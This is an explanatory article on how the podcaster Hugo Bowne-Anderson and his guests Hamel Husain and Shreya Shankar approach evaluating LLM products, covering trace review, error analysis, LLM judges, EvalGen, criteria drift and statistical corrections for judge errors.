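# Hugo Bowne-Anderson's conversations with Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on evaluating AI products

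## The podcast, the guests and what they mean by evals

*Vanishing Gradients* is a podcast and livestream series in which the data scientist Hugo Bowne-Anderson interviews people who build software with artificial intelligence. His guests have included the machine learning engineer Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. On the show, they explained how a company can test whether a product built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works as intended. Practitioners call these tests "evals", short for evaluations.

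Their advice rests on two claims. People should read the records of what a product did before they choose a metric for it. If they then use a program to do the grading, they should trust it only after comparing its verdicts with labels that people assigned. Husain thinks most teams don't work this way, though neither claim sounds controversial. Announcing the 2025 livestream *10 Things I Hate About Evals with Hamel Husain*, Bowne-Anderson said it would cover mistakes Husain keeps seeing: off-the-shelf metrics, dashboards that hide real errors, and language models that grade other language models with no human judgement behind them.

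### The speakers and the episodes

Bowne-Anderson started *Vanishing Gradients* in February 2022 as a podcast about data science in general. He has since turned it towards AI products, and he now describes it as "a podcast for people who build with AI". He also works as a consultant and educator.

Husain writes on *Hamel Husain's Blog* that he has more than 20 years of experience as a machine learning engineer, including jobs at Airbnb and GitHub. His work includes early language-model research that OpenAI used for code understanding, and several open-source tools. He now consults through his firm, Parlance Labs, and describes his aim as bringing data science back to AI. That aim explains much of his advice, because he sees debugging an AI product as mostly old-fashioned data analysis.

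Shankar comes to the problem from working with large amounts of data. She works on DocETL, a system for running language models over large collections of documents. Her projects include databases of police misconduct reports and large sets of customer transcripts, according to the *Vanishing Gradients* notes for her 2025 episode. Nobody can read a million outputs, so someone in her position has to decide which ones people will read and what to do about the rest.

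According to Vanishing Gradients' *Episode Archive* and the show notes from 2026, Husain has taken part in at least seven recordings and Shankar in at least two.

| Date | Episode | Guest | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2022 | 9, "AutoML, Literate Programming, and Data Tooling Cargo Cults" | Husain | Interview, 102 minutes |
| 26 June 2024 | 29 and 30, "Lessons from a Year of Building with LLMs" | Husain and Shankar, with three others | Livestreamed roundtable in two parts, 90 and 75 minutes |
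| 12 August 2024 | 33, "What We Learned Teaching LLMs to 1,000s of Data Scientists" | Husain, with Dan Becker | Interview, 85 minutes |
| 21 February 2025 | 45, "Your AI application is broken" | Husain | Interview, 77 minutes |
| 17 June 2025 | 50, "A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products" | Husain | Guest session in Bowne-Anderson's course, 28 minutes |
| 29 August 2025 | 57, "AI Agents and LLM Judges at Scale" | Shankar | Guest session in Bowne-Anderson's course, 41 minutes |
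| 30 September 2025 | 60, "10 Things I Hate About AI Evals" | Husain | Livestream, 73 minutes |
| 4 September 2026 | "The Rise of the AI Scientist" | Husain | Interview, 70 minutes |

The 2022 interview predates ChatGPT and has little to do with language models. Bowne-Anderson's *Vanishing Gradients* notes for it list Husain's early consulting for casinos and restaurants, computational notebooks, and AutoML, the automation of choosing and tuning machine learning models. The two men discussed which parts of machine learning to automate and which to leave alone. Husain returns to much the same question in 2025 and 2026, this time about evals.

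Husain and Shankar appeared on the podcast together in June 2024. They had just written a report for the publisher O'Reilly with Eugene Yan, Bryan Bischof, Charles Frye and Jason Liu. Its last part, *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part III)* (2024), invited readers to a live event on 20 June, where all of them except Liu, who could not attend, discussed the report's 42 lessons. The livestream page lists 1,549 attendees. Bowne-Anderson released the recording six days after the event as *Lessons from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part 1)* and *Part 2*. In September 2025 Husain and Shankar also gave a joint interview to Lenny's Newsletter, a publication and podcast on building products, and Bowne-Anderson linked to the interview in his notes for Episode 60.

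All three speakers sell courses on these subjects. Husain and Shankar run a paid course called AI Evals for Engineers & PMs (product managers), which by Husain's count has had more than 5,000 students from over 500 companies. Bowne-Anderson has his own paid course on building LLM applications. He advertises both in the show notes. In June 2025 he offered listeners $800 off the evals course, with a discount code containing his first name, and in September 2026 he offered 25% off. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but the guests earn money when others take up evals, and the host is helping to fill their classes.

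Much of the evidence is consulting experience. In *AI Evals*, a long guide that collects questions from their students, Husain and Shankar report spending 60 to 80% of development time on evaluation and error analysis (reading and sorting a product's records). That range comes from projects the two of them worked on. Finding out whether a team that spent 20% would have built something worse would take a comparison between teams. They are fairly open about this. They begin the guide with a warning that it contains "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", and they tell readers to use their own judgement.

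Simon Willison, an experienced software developer with no stake in the course, also supports evals. When the first version of the guide came out, titled *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison (2025) noted that it originated in a paid course. He still called a robust approach to evals the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and ones whose makers just hope they work, though this is an independent opinion rather than a measured result.

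### Product evals and benchmarks

People use the word "evals" for two different things. A benchmark compares general-purpose models on a shared set of tasks. Husain and Shankar give GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Terminal-Bench (complex work in a command-line environment) and MMLU (knowledge and reasoning across many subjects) as examples. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so a newcomer who has followed AI in the news will probably think of benchmarks. A product eval tests whether a particular AI product does what its makers want, and this is what the two guests nearly always mean.

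A product eval examines the whole product, which includes the model, its prompts (the written instructions it receives), the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, the tools it can use and the surrounding application code. Each eval checks one behaviour on relevant examples. Most products need several evals because they can go wrong in many ways.

The guide uses the example of an order-cancellation agent. An agent is a language model that can take actions through software tools. Suppose a customer has two open orders with an online shop, one for a kettle and one for a pair of shoes, and writes in to cancel the shoes. The agent fetches her orders, picks one, calls the shop's cancellation tool, waits for the reply and writes back to her. Husain and Shankar suggest checking whether the agent selected the correct order and whether it waited for the tool to succeed before telling the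 customer that the order was cancelled. An agent that picks the wrong order would cancel the kettle, and one that doesn't wait could tell her the shoes are cancelled when they are still going to be delivered.

They argue that a high score on GPQA Diamond or Terminal-Bench reveals little about either check, because those benchmarks have no access to the shop's systems. A stronger model will probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and the guide says benchmark scores help a team choose a promising model to start from. But if the shop's tool replies "accepted" as soon as a request joins a queue, before anything has happened to the order, even an excellent model might misreport cancellations. Only a test against that tool would reveal the problem.

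The two kinds of test also differ in what counts as a good score. A company that publishes a benchmark result wants the number as high as possible. Husain and Shankar tell teams to be wary of a product that passes 100% of its own evals, because the tests are probably too easy. They suggest that a 70% pass rate might come from a more meaningful set. This rule of thumb needs some care, because it matters a good deal which 30% fails. An agent that cancels the wrong order three times in ten, for example, should not be released to customers.

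Another of Bowne-Anderson's guests, William Horton of the healthcare company Maven Clinic, bases his standards on how serious a mistake would be. Bowne-Anderson (2026), in *Vanishing Gradients*, quotes him accepting nine passes out of ten on many tests of tool use because the tenth is not worth the effort. But Horton's team launched its assistant without answers about insurance benefits, where an error could affect a decision involving $15,000 of fertility coverage. The team added those answers only after they had met a separate standard for release.

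The definition of evals has also varied a little. The show notes to the 2024 Vanishing Gradients roundtable define them as automated tests of an LLM's performance and output quality. The guide's definition is broader, covering the entire product and including human review as a way of running an eval. The difference may only reflect who was writing, since the host was summarising for newcomers and the two teachers were setting out their subject. It still matters, because someone who takes "eval" to mean an automated test leaves out human review, the step Husain and Shankar care about most.

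### Traces, failure modes and LLM judges

To run either check on the cancellation agent, the shop needs a trace, the full record of one interaction with an AI product. For the customer with the shoes, the trace holds her message, the list of orders the agent fetched, the call to the cancellation tool with an order number, the tool's reply and the agent's closing message. A reviewer who sees only the conversation cannot tell whether the order was cancelled, because "Your order has been cancelled" reads the same whether the tool succeeded, failed or never ran.

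According to the guide, software vendors disagree about where a trace begins and ends. The guide's own usage is also slightly inconsistent, since one passage starts the trace at a single user query and another treats it as the record of a whole session. The two definitions are equivalent for a short cancellation but not for a forty-message conversation, so a team counting failures per trace would have to use one definition consistently.

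If a reviewer finds the agent announcing a cancellation too early in a dozen traces, rather than just one, the shop has a failure mode, a recurring kind of mistake in a product. The name "Announces cancellation before the tool confirms it" describes what went wrong for the customer without specifying the cause. The model may have misread the tool's reply, a prompt may have included an instruction to reassure people quickly, or the application code may have passed on the reply too late. The name is also specific enough for someone to count the failures and then test for them. A general score for "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false or invented statements, would combine the early announcement with errors such as an invented refund policy, which would need a different repair. According to the Vanishing Gradients notes for Episode 60, Husain dismisses hallucination scores as a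 waste of time.

How a team tests for a failure mode depends on the failure. The guide lists code assertions, human review, LLM judges and online experiments, and recommends code wherever an objective rule can settle the matter. Early announcement is a fair candidate for code if the agent's confirmations have recognisable wording, because a short program can check the trace to see whether the tool's success reply comes before the message to the customer. Horton's team at Maven had an even simpler case. Their assistant claimed in one reply to have been "made by Google", so their eval only had to search for that phrase.

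Other failures are hard to handle this way. Suppose the customer ordered two things last week and writes "cancel the thing I ordered last week". Whether the agent should ask which one she means or cancel the likelier one depends on how much questioning the shop considers good service, so a reviewer needs to know the business to judge. For such failures the guide recommends an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the outputs of an AI product. The judge receives the trace, or the relevant part of it, with a description of what counts as a pass, and returns a verdict. It can grade far more traces than a person could. But because it is a language model, it is open to the same sorts of error as the agent it grades, and those errors can't be spotted from the verdict alone.

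When Husain and Shankar write about aligning a judge, they mean making its verdicts agree with those of the people whose judgement it stands in for. If the shop's head of customer service would fail a trace, a well-aligned judge fails it too. Bowne-Anderson uses the word the same way when he points listeners of Episode 60 to an earlier interview with Philip Carter of the software company Honeycomb about aligning an LLM judge with "your domain expertise".

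Researchers in AI safety usually use "alignment" much more broadly, to mean that an AI system's goals match what its developers or users intend. A judge could agree with a human expert on every trace and still give no assurance about the goals of the agent it was grading. Agreement is also of little value if the human reviewer is careless. The guide usually advises making one domain expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator", the final authority on quality, so the judge has to match that person's labels. But those labels can change, because reviewers revise their idea of a good answer as they read more answers, which Husain and Shankar call criteria drift. The shop may therefore find that its expert no longer applies the standard it set for its judge in the first week.

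## 2024: Checking an automatic grader against human judgement

The term "criteria drift" comes from a study of automatic graders that Shankar published in April 2024, two months before she and Husain appeared on the podcast together. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed that developers with too many outputs to read were using a second language model to grade them, usually with no way to check the grader. Like the model it grades, the grader can ignore an instruction, invent a fact, or change its grade because someone reworded the prompt. If the shop's agent takes the reply "accepted" to mean that an order is cancelled, a grader reading the same trace might well do the same and pass it.

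The paper mentions a preprint in which MIT researchers claimed that GPT-4 could ace the university's electrical engineering and computer science exam. Critics debunked the claim within hours, partly because the researchers had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers. Using another company's model as the judge probably helps less than one would hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

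### EvalGen

Shankar and her co-authors built a tool called EvalGen, which helps a developer write checks and shows how well they match the developer's own grades. GPT-4 reads the product's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as a word limit or a tone. The developer edits the list and decides whether code or a language model should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, each returning true or false.

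While GPT-4 works, the developer reads outputs one at a time and gives each a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen uses the candidate checks that have already run to alternate between outputs that seem bad and outputs that seem fine, so that the developer grades some of both. For each criterion, it keeps the candidate check that best matches the grades, provided that check doesn't reject too many good outputs.

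Three quantities describe the match. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its parts is low. A set of checks that fails everything has perfect coverage, but its false failure rate is also 1, so its alignment is zero. Adding a check can raise both coverage and the false failure rate but can't lower either, so a longer list of checks isn't automatically better.

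The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria and checks without human help on the criteria. One of the two test tasks was to extract facts such as symptoms from transcripts of doctor-patient calls without revealing personal information, and the other was to write descriptions of Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all of those grades, and EvalGen received only 16 per task.

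| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (of which bad) | 84 (27) | 84 (27) | 100 (49) | 100 (49) |
| Checks kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On the product task, EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, against 24 for SPADE's nine, and EvalGen needed far fewer grades. But the authors supplied EvalGen's criteria themselves, after writing the prompts and with every output available to them. The test therefore shows what a well-informed person can add, and may overstate how well the tool would work for other people. It also can't separate the benefit of better criteria from the benefit of EvalGen's way of selecting checks. Neither system was accurate enough to run unsupervised,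 since both missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs and rejected about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions.

### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each to check a prompt that extracted well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Eight of the nine liked the suggested criteria. Asked afterwards whether the checks matched their grades, the participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues thought the low ratings were mainly due to participants being unsure what they wanted as they graded.

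Five of the nine changed their criteria along the way. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more, they accepted answers in which most entries were proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet contained only "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues concluded that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading, so no one can fix the criteria completely in advance.

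The study had nine volunteers, recruited through a Twitter post. That is enough to show that criteria drift happens to experienced developers, but not how often it happens or whether the criteria would settle after a few more hours. Shankar and her coauthors doubt that they would settle, because participants were adapting to the particular outputs in front of them. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so its coverage figures are weak evidence about graders in late 2026. The finding about criteria drift should stay relevant for longer because it is about people.

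In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their scores were only moderately consistent. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance, and the relative weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. This looks more like ordinary inconsistency than like people learning what they want. Even so, when the team tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings, its apparent gains disappeared after they corrected for the change in human scores. If the shop's expert disagrees with the judge, she may also disagree with the label she gave last month. She could check by relabelling some old traces without looking at her first answers.

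### Husain's procedure for building a judge

In October, Husain (2024) published his own procedure, which he calls "critique shadowing", in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. The article draws on his work with more than 30 companies and lists Shankar's paper as recommended reading.

The team first chooses a single domain expert, such as the shop's head of customer service. She reads a varied set of interactions, marks each as a pass or a fail, and writes a critique explaining why in enough detail for a new employee to follow. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until he stops seeing new failure modes. The developers fix any obvious errors before they build a judge. They then add some of her critiques to the judge's prompt as examples, compare its verdicts with hers, and revise the prompt until the two agree well enough.

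Husain's main example is Honeycomb, whose product turned plain-language requests into database queries. After three rounds, the judge reached more than 90% agreement with the expert, Phillip Carter. Roughly half of the queries were failures, so that figure means more than it would for a product that rarely fails. But Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet containing the judge's critiques and verdicts, and Carter added his own. A reviewer who sees the verdict first may lean towards it. Carter also said the judge's critiques made him realise he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. Some of the agreement could therefore have come from Carter moving towards the judge's view. That may have improved his standards, but the judge would probably have agreed with him less often if he had labelled the queries without seeing its answers.

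Husain has since narrowed what each judge checks. The Honeycomb judge gave one verdict on the whole query, and his 2024 guide left specialised judges to the last step. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) objects to putting an entire rubric into one request and asks for a pass or fail on a narrow criterion, which in practice means one failure mode per judge. Several of EvalGen's users had wanted something similar, because a single thumbs down didn't record which criterion the output had failed. Between Husain's two pieces, the Vanishing Gradients notes for Episode 60 advertised a step-by-step method for building trustworthy judges and a way to use domain experts without endless review committees.

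The 2026 article also divides the human labels into three sets, as machine learning engineers do when they train a classifier. The training set supplies examples for the judge's prompt. The team revises the prompt against the development set as often as it likes. It keeps the test set aside to measure the finished judge, because a prompt revised twenty times to suit the same fifty traces may work well only on those traces. Husain complains that hardly anyone does this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that research tools also rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it. Arawjo was also one of EvalGen's authors.

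### Pass or fail, or a score out of five

Husain objects to 1-to-5 scales because, he argues, nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, and different graders draw the line in different places. A team that sees an average helpfulness score of 3.6 doesn't know what to fix. He adds that in the data he has analysed, such scores tend not to correlate with an expert's verdicts. That would be strong evidence against the scales, but he has not published the data.

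Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10. So the choice of scale does change the result, as Husain suspects, but this independent evidence is indirect because they didn't test pass or fail. They also cite earlier work in which people graded more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. Husain's practical argument is better. Somebody eventually has to decide whether a trace needs fixing, and with a binary label, the expert has to decide while she is looking at it.

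A binary label loses information. In one example from Husain's 2024 guide, an assistant cancels a customer's flight without asking for confirmation. The expert passes it because the customer got what they asked for, but writes in the critique that the missing confirmation was a critical oversight. This trace counts the same as a flawless one in the pass rate. The pass rate also wouldn't rise if an agent went from dreadful to nearly acceptable. The critiques record these differences, but a team can't average critiques. A separate check for whether the assistant asked before cancelling would recover the lost detail, so binary labels make more sense for narrow criteria than for the overall verdict Husain began with.

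### Measuring a judge's errors and correcting for them

A team can compare the judge's pass and fail labels with the expert's by computing two rates. The true positive rate is the share of outputs passed by the expert that the judge also passes. The true negative rate is the share of outputs failed by the expert that the judge also fails. EvalGen's coverage is a true negative rate, and its false failure rate is one minus the true positive rate.

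A judge can have high accuracy and still miss every failure. Suppose the expert labels 1,000 traces and marks 50 as failures. A judge that passes every trace agrees with her on the other 950, so it is 95% accurate. Its true positive rate is 1, but its true negative rate is 0 because it catches none of the failures.

Real judges can come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues used 14 models to judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. Their accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four models judged it invalid raised that to 30.9%.

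Husain recommends reporting precision and recall instead of accuracy. Recall on failures is the true negative rate. Precision is the share of the judge's failure verdicts that are correct, and it can be surprisingly low. On the 1,000 traces above, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.80 would flag 40 of the 50 real failures along with 95 good traces, so about seven in ten of its failure verdicts would be wrong.

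The two rates also allow a team to correct the pass rate that a judge reports. The judge's passes consist of real passes that it recognises and real failures that it misses:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × TPR + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − TNR)

Here TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

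*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the traces that deserve to pass, fails 80% of those that don't, and passes 76% overall. The estimated true pass rate is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80, so the judge's pass rate is four points too low. If only 30% of traces deserved to pass, the same judge would pass 41%, which is eleven points too high.

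The correction treats the expert's labels as the truth, so it can't fix labels that are careless or drift over time. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new traces as on the labelled ones. It still works if the share of failures changes, but not if the failures become harder to spot. That can happen when a team replaces the model behind its agent, because the new model may fail in subtler ways. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates across models depends on those rates staying the same.

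The two rates must also add up to clearly more than 1. If they are 0.96 and 0.20, much like those of Jain's judges, the denominator is 0.16, and a one-point change in the observed pass rate moves the corrected figure by about six points. With a judge this weak, the team would do better to read more traces.

Finally, the rates are estimates. In one of Lee's examples, a team needs about 200 human labels, half of them failures, to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. A shop whose agent fails 5% of the time would have to read about 2,000 random traces to find 100 failures. If it used the judge to help find them, it would mostly find failures the judge already catches, and would overestimate the true negative rate.

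Arawjo goes further and warns researchers never to run statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when agreement with people is high. In one of his demonstrations, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a difference that looked highly significant but was false. He recommends a related correction, prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. His software requires at least 15 labels to apply it.

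### How often judges agree with experts

Recent measurements vary a great deal with the task, but some are encouraging. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts on three narrow questions, and the agreement on each fell within the range of agreement among the experts. The judges in both papers applied a defined rubric.

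Judges do worse when asked only which of two things is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The estimate for humans was 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The human figure also depends on the method, and a more common calculation gave 83% on the 50 pairs it could cover. Ranking research proposals is also very different from checking whether an agent cancelled the right order.

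Medicine is closer to what a company might test. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems, then gave three frontier models the same comparisons. The model judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. OpenEvidence, the company whose system ranked first, also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of products, though less so about the gap between judges and physicians. The judges worked without labelled examples, so the study shows what happens when a team skips Husain's procedure but doesn't show how much the procedure would have helped. The physicians agreed with one another only 74% to 77% of the time, so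 if a team relied on a single expert, even a judge that copied that expert perfectly would still often disagree with others.

Asking several models doesn't replace the expert. In Feng's study, the rankings from a panel of judges had almost no correlation with the physicians' rankings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each came closer on their own. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When comparing pairs of replies to hateful posts, one model scored 0.39 with other models and 0.11 with the experts. A team that checked its judge against a second model would have been much too confident in it. Stronger judges are still biased, though less so. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the better models changed 14.7% of its verdicts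 when the researchers changed only the order of the two answers.

The nearest evidence for a tool-using agent like the shop's comes from *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested six judges on 3,808 synthetic tasks in which an agent had to choose the right tools and call them in the right order. On the hardest requests, with no correct answer to consult, all six judges, large and small, scored between 77% and 82% against a rule-based grader. Asking them to reason step by step made almost no difference. A structured rubric added up to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent, but for another it helped less, and on the hard requests it lowered the score. A team would have to use its own labels to check whether a rubric had helped.

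## 2025: Reading the records before choosing a metric

A judge that agrees with the expert is only useful if it checks for something that matters. The 2025 episodes deal with the earlier question of what to check. Husain and Shankar answer it with error analysis, in which people read traces, note what went wrong, group the notes into failure modes and count them. The team chooses a metric only after this analysis.

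### How error analysis works

The shop would start with a random sample of its agent's traces. Its head of customer service would read each one and note anything that went wrong, without a list of errors to look for. Qualitative researchers call this open coding. Husain and Shankar think a detailed list could do harm at this stage, because reviewers who are busy checking each item overlook problems that aren't on it.

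In the July 2025 version of their guide, Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace. If the agent opens the wrong customer's account, everything it does afterwards will be wrong too, and noting each later error would count the same mistake several times. They have since added that reviewers should also record problems the model didn't cause. In their example, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives her no tracking link. The agent may have no way to fetch one, but the customer still lacks it, so the reviewer records the problem and leaves the cause for later.

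The reviewer then groups her notes into a small set of failure modes, a step called axial coding. "Confirmed before the tool replied" and "said cancelled, still pending" belong together. But notes with similar wording can describe different problems. Husain and Shankar give the example of "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long", which need different repairs.

Counting the notes in each group gives a rough order of work, but severity matters too. If a hundred traces contain fifteen replies that are too chatty and two cancellations of the wrong order, the shop should probably deal with the cancellations first.

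Many of these failures don't need an eval. Often the prompt leaves out a preference, such as short answers, and the team can simply add it. If a failure persists, Husain and Shankar favour a code check where one is possible. An LLM judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so they reserve judges for failures the team expects to work on repeatedly.

In Episode 57 of Vanishing Gradients, Shankar explained why people need to review the first 50 to 100 traces. In their 2025 guide, Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 and continuing until new traces reveal no new failure modes, a point called saturation. For later rounds, they suggest several methods, including stratified sampling, which means dividing the traces into groups, such as types of customer, and drawing some from each. If 2% of the shop's customers are businesses, a random sample of 100 traces would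 include about two from businesses on average, with a 13% chance of including none.

### Police misconduct records

Episode 57 also draws on Shankar's work on databases of police misconduct reports. Such collections can be too large for people to read in full, so the team reads a sample and uses it to improve the instructions a language model applies to the rest.

DocETL, the system Shankar works on, divides such a job into steps. In a map step, a language model follows the same instruction for every document, such as extracting the names of the officers involved. A reduce step then combines related results, such as all the entries about one officer. A mistake in the map step can cause errors in the reduce step. If one document yields "Officer Garcia" and another yields a full name, the system might treat one person as two, or merge two officers who share a surname.

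After reading a sample of the outputs, the team could change its instructions to ask for full names. It might also split long documents into parts. Husain and Shankar explain in their guide that a model can overlook details in the middle of a long text, so smaller pieces work better for listing everything of a certain kind.

DocETL can also make some repairs automatically, such as retrying a step when its output fails a check. In "gleaning", a model describes what is missing or wrong in the output, and the system uses that feedback to try again. These methods help when somebody has already specified what a good output contains. If the instructions asked only for a name, a validator would accept a surname alone, though a person trying to tell two officers apart would notice that it wasn't enough.

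Husain and Shankar accept outside reviewers for mechanical tasks, such as identifying a phone number, once a domain expert has settled the rules. Outside reviewers could probably also check whether a name appears in a document, but an expert would still need to decide whether an incident counts as misconduct.

Even 90% agreement between reviewers and the outputs might be too low for publication. If that figure applied to each field separately, and the errors were independent, only 59% of records with five fields would be entirely correct. Some errors are also much worse than others. A misspelt street name does little harm, but attributing misconduct to the wrong officer could damage that person's reputation, and missing a name could hide a pattern of abuse. A newsroom might use such a database to decide which files to read, then check the original documents before naming anyone.

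### An apartment-leasing assistant

The best-known commercial example is Nurture Boss, whose software helps apartment complex managers with tenants, marketing and sales. The company let Husain use some of its anonymised data for teaching, he says in *How to Master AI Evals*, a joint interview with Shankar. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes what the team found. Episode 50 is based on this article, according to Bowne-Anderson's 2025 episode notes.

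The founder's team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation beside a space for notes. They wrote down any behaviour they didn't want, used a language model to turn the notes into a list of failure modes, and counted each one in a spreadsheet. Three groups accounted for more than 60% of all the problems:

- The assistant lost the context of a conversation or replied awkwardly.
- It didn't recognise when to transfer someone to a person.
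- It had trouble with rescheduling, mainly because it mishandled dates.

When people wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now", the assistant got the date wrong 66% of the time. The team sorted the date errors into types, wrote tests for them and worked on the product until its success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

That is a large improvement, but Husain doesn't say how many conversations either percentage came from. If the first figure was based on 30 requests, the true failure rate could plausibly have been between about 50% and 80%, but sampling error of that size couldn't explain the rise to 95%. A bigger concern is that the team measured its progress with tests written for the errors it had already found, so the assistant may have done worse on new ways of describing a date.

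It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from error analysis, because a company whose assistant gets two thirds of such dates wrong would probably hear about it from customers. Reading conversations may have helped more with the failed handoffs, since a prospective tenant who can't reach a person may just rent somewhere else.

### What a sample of 100 can miss

Simple arithmetic, not taken from Husain or Shankar, can test the advice to read about 100 traces. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of traces, a random sample of *n* traces has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of containing no example of it.

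| Share of traces with the failure | Chance of none in 50 | Chance of none in 100 | Traces needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | less than 0.1% | 29 |
| 3% | 22% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 2,995 |

A reviewer who reads 100 traces will usually find a failure that affects 3% of interactions, but more than a third of the time she will miss one that affects 1%. These figures assume that she recognises the failure when she sees it.

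Reading until saturation works better for rare failures as a group than for any single one. The guide doesn't specify how many traces without a new failure mode are enough, but if 50 new traces show none, all the undiscovered failure modes combined probably affect less than about 6% of traces. This estimate is slightly optimistic because the team keeps reading until it gets such a run, but it's a reasonable basis for deciding what to fix first.

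A sample of 100 traces is a poor basis for deciding that a product is safe, because it has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one trace out of a thousand. If the shop handles 20,000 cancellations a month, that failure would affect about 20 customers a month. That might be tolerable if the failure were a clumsy apology, but not if the agent were giving out other customers' home addresses.

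For rare failures, Husain and Shankar recommend searching for traces with a suspicious feature, such as repeated retries, unusual length or a particular sequence of tool calls. The team can also write synthetic requests to provoke the failure. Both methods work only if someone already suspects the problem, and neither measures how common it is among all users. Husain and Shankar therefore advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

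Husain and Shankar generally oppose writing evals before anyone has seen a failure, and tell teams to "write evaluators for errors you discover, not errors you imagine." This is sensible for tone or awkward dialogue, where a team could imagine endless problems. It would be bad advice for leaked addresses, which the shop can foresee without reading anything. In the guide, they accept early evals for constraints where success is clear from the start. They also recommend guardrails, fast checks that run before a reply reaches the user, for obvious and serious failures such as leaks of personal data. A team that remembered only the quoted advice could easily miss these exceptions.

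### Ready-made scores and the ten mistakes

Evaluation software often comes with scores for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and hallucination. Husain calls such generic metrics "worse than useless" in the field guide. He has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a helpfulness score while their users still struggled with basic tasks. The shop could have the same problem, since a friendly, complete message might score well for helpfulness even if the cancellation it announces never happened. Husain also argues that a dashboard full of scores divides a team's attention among things that may not matter to users.

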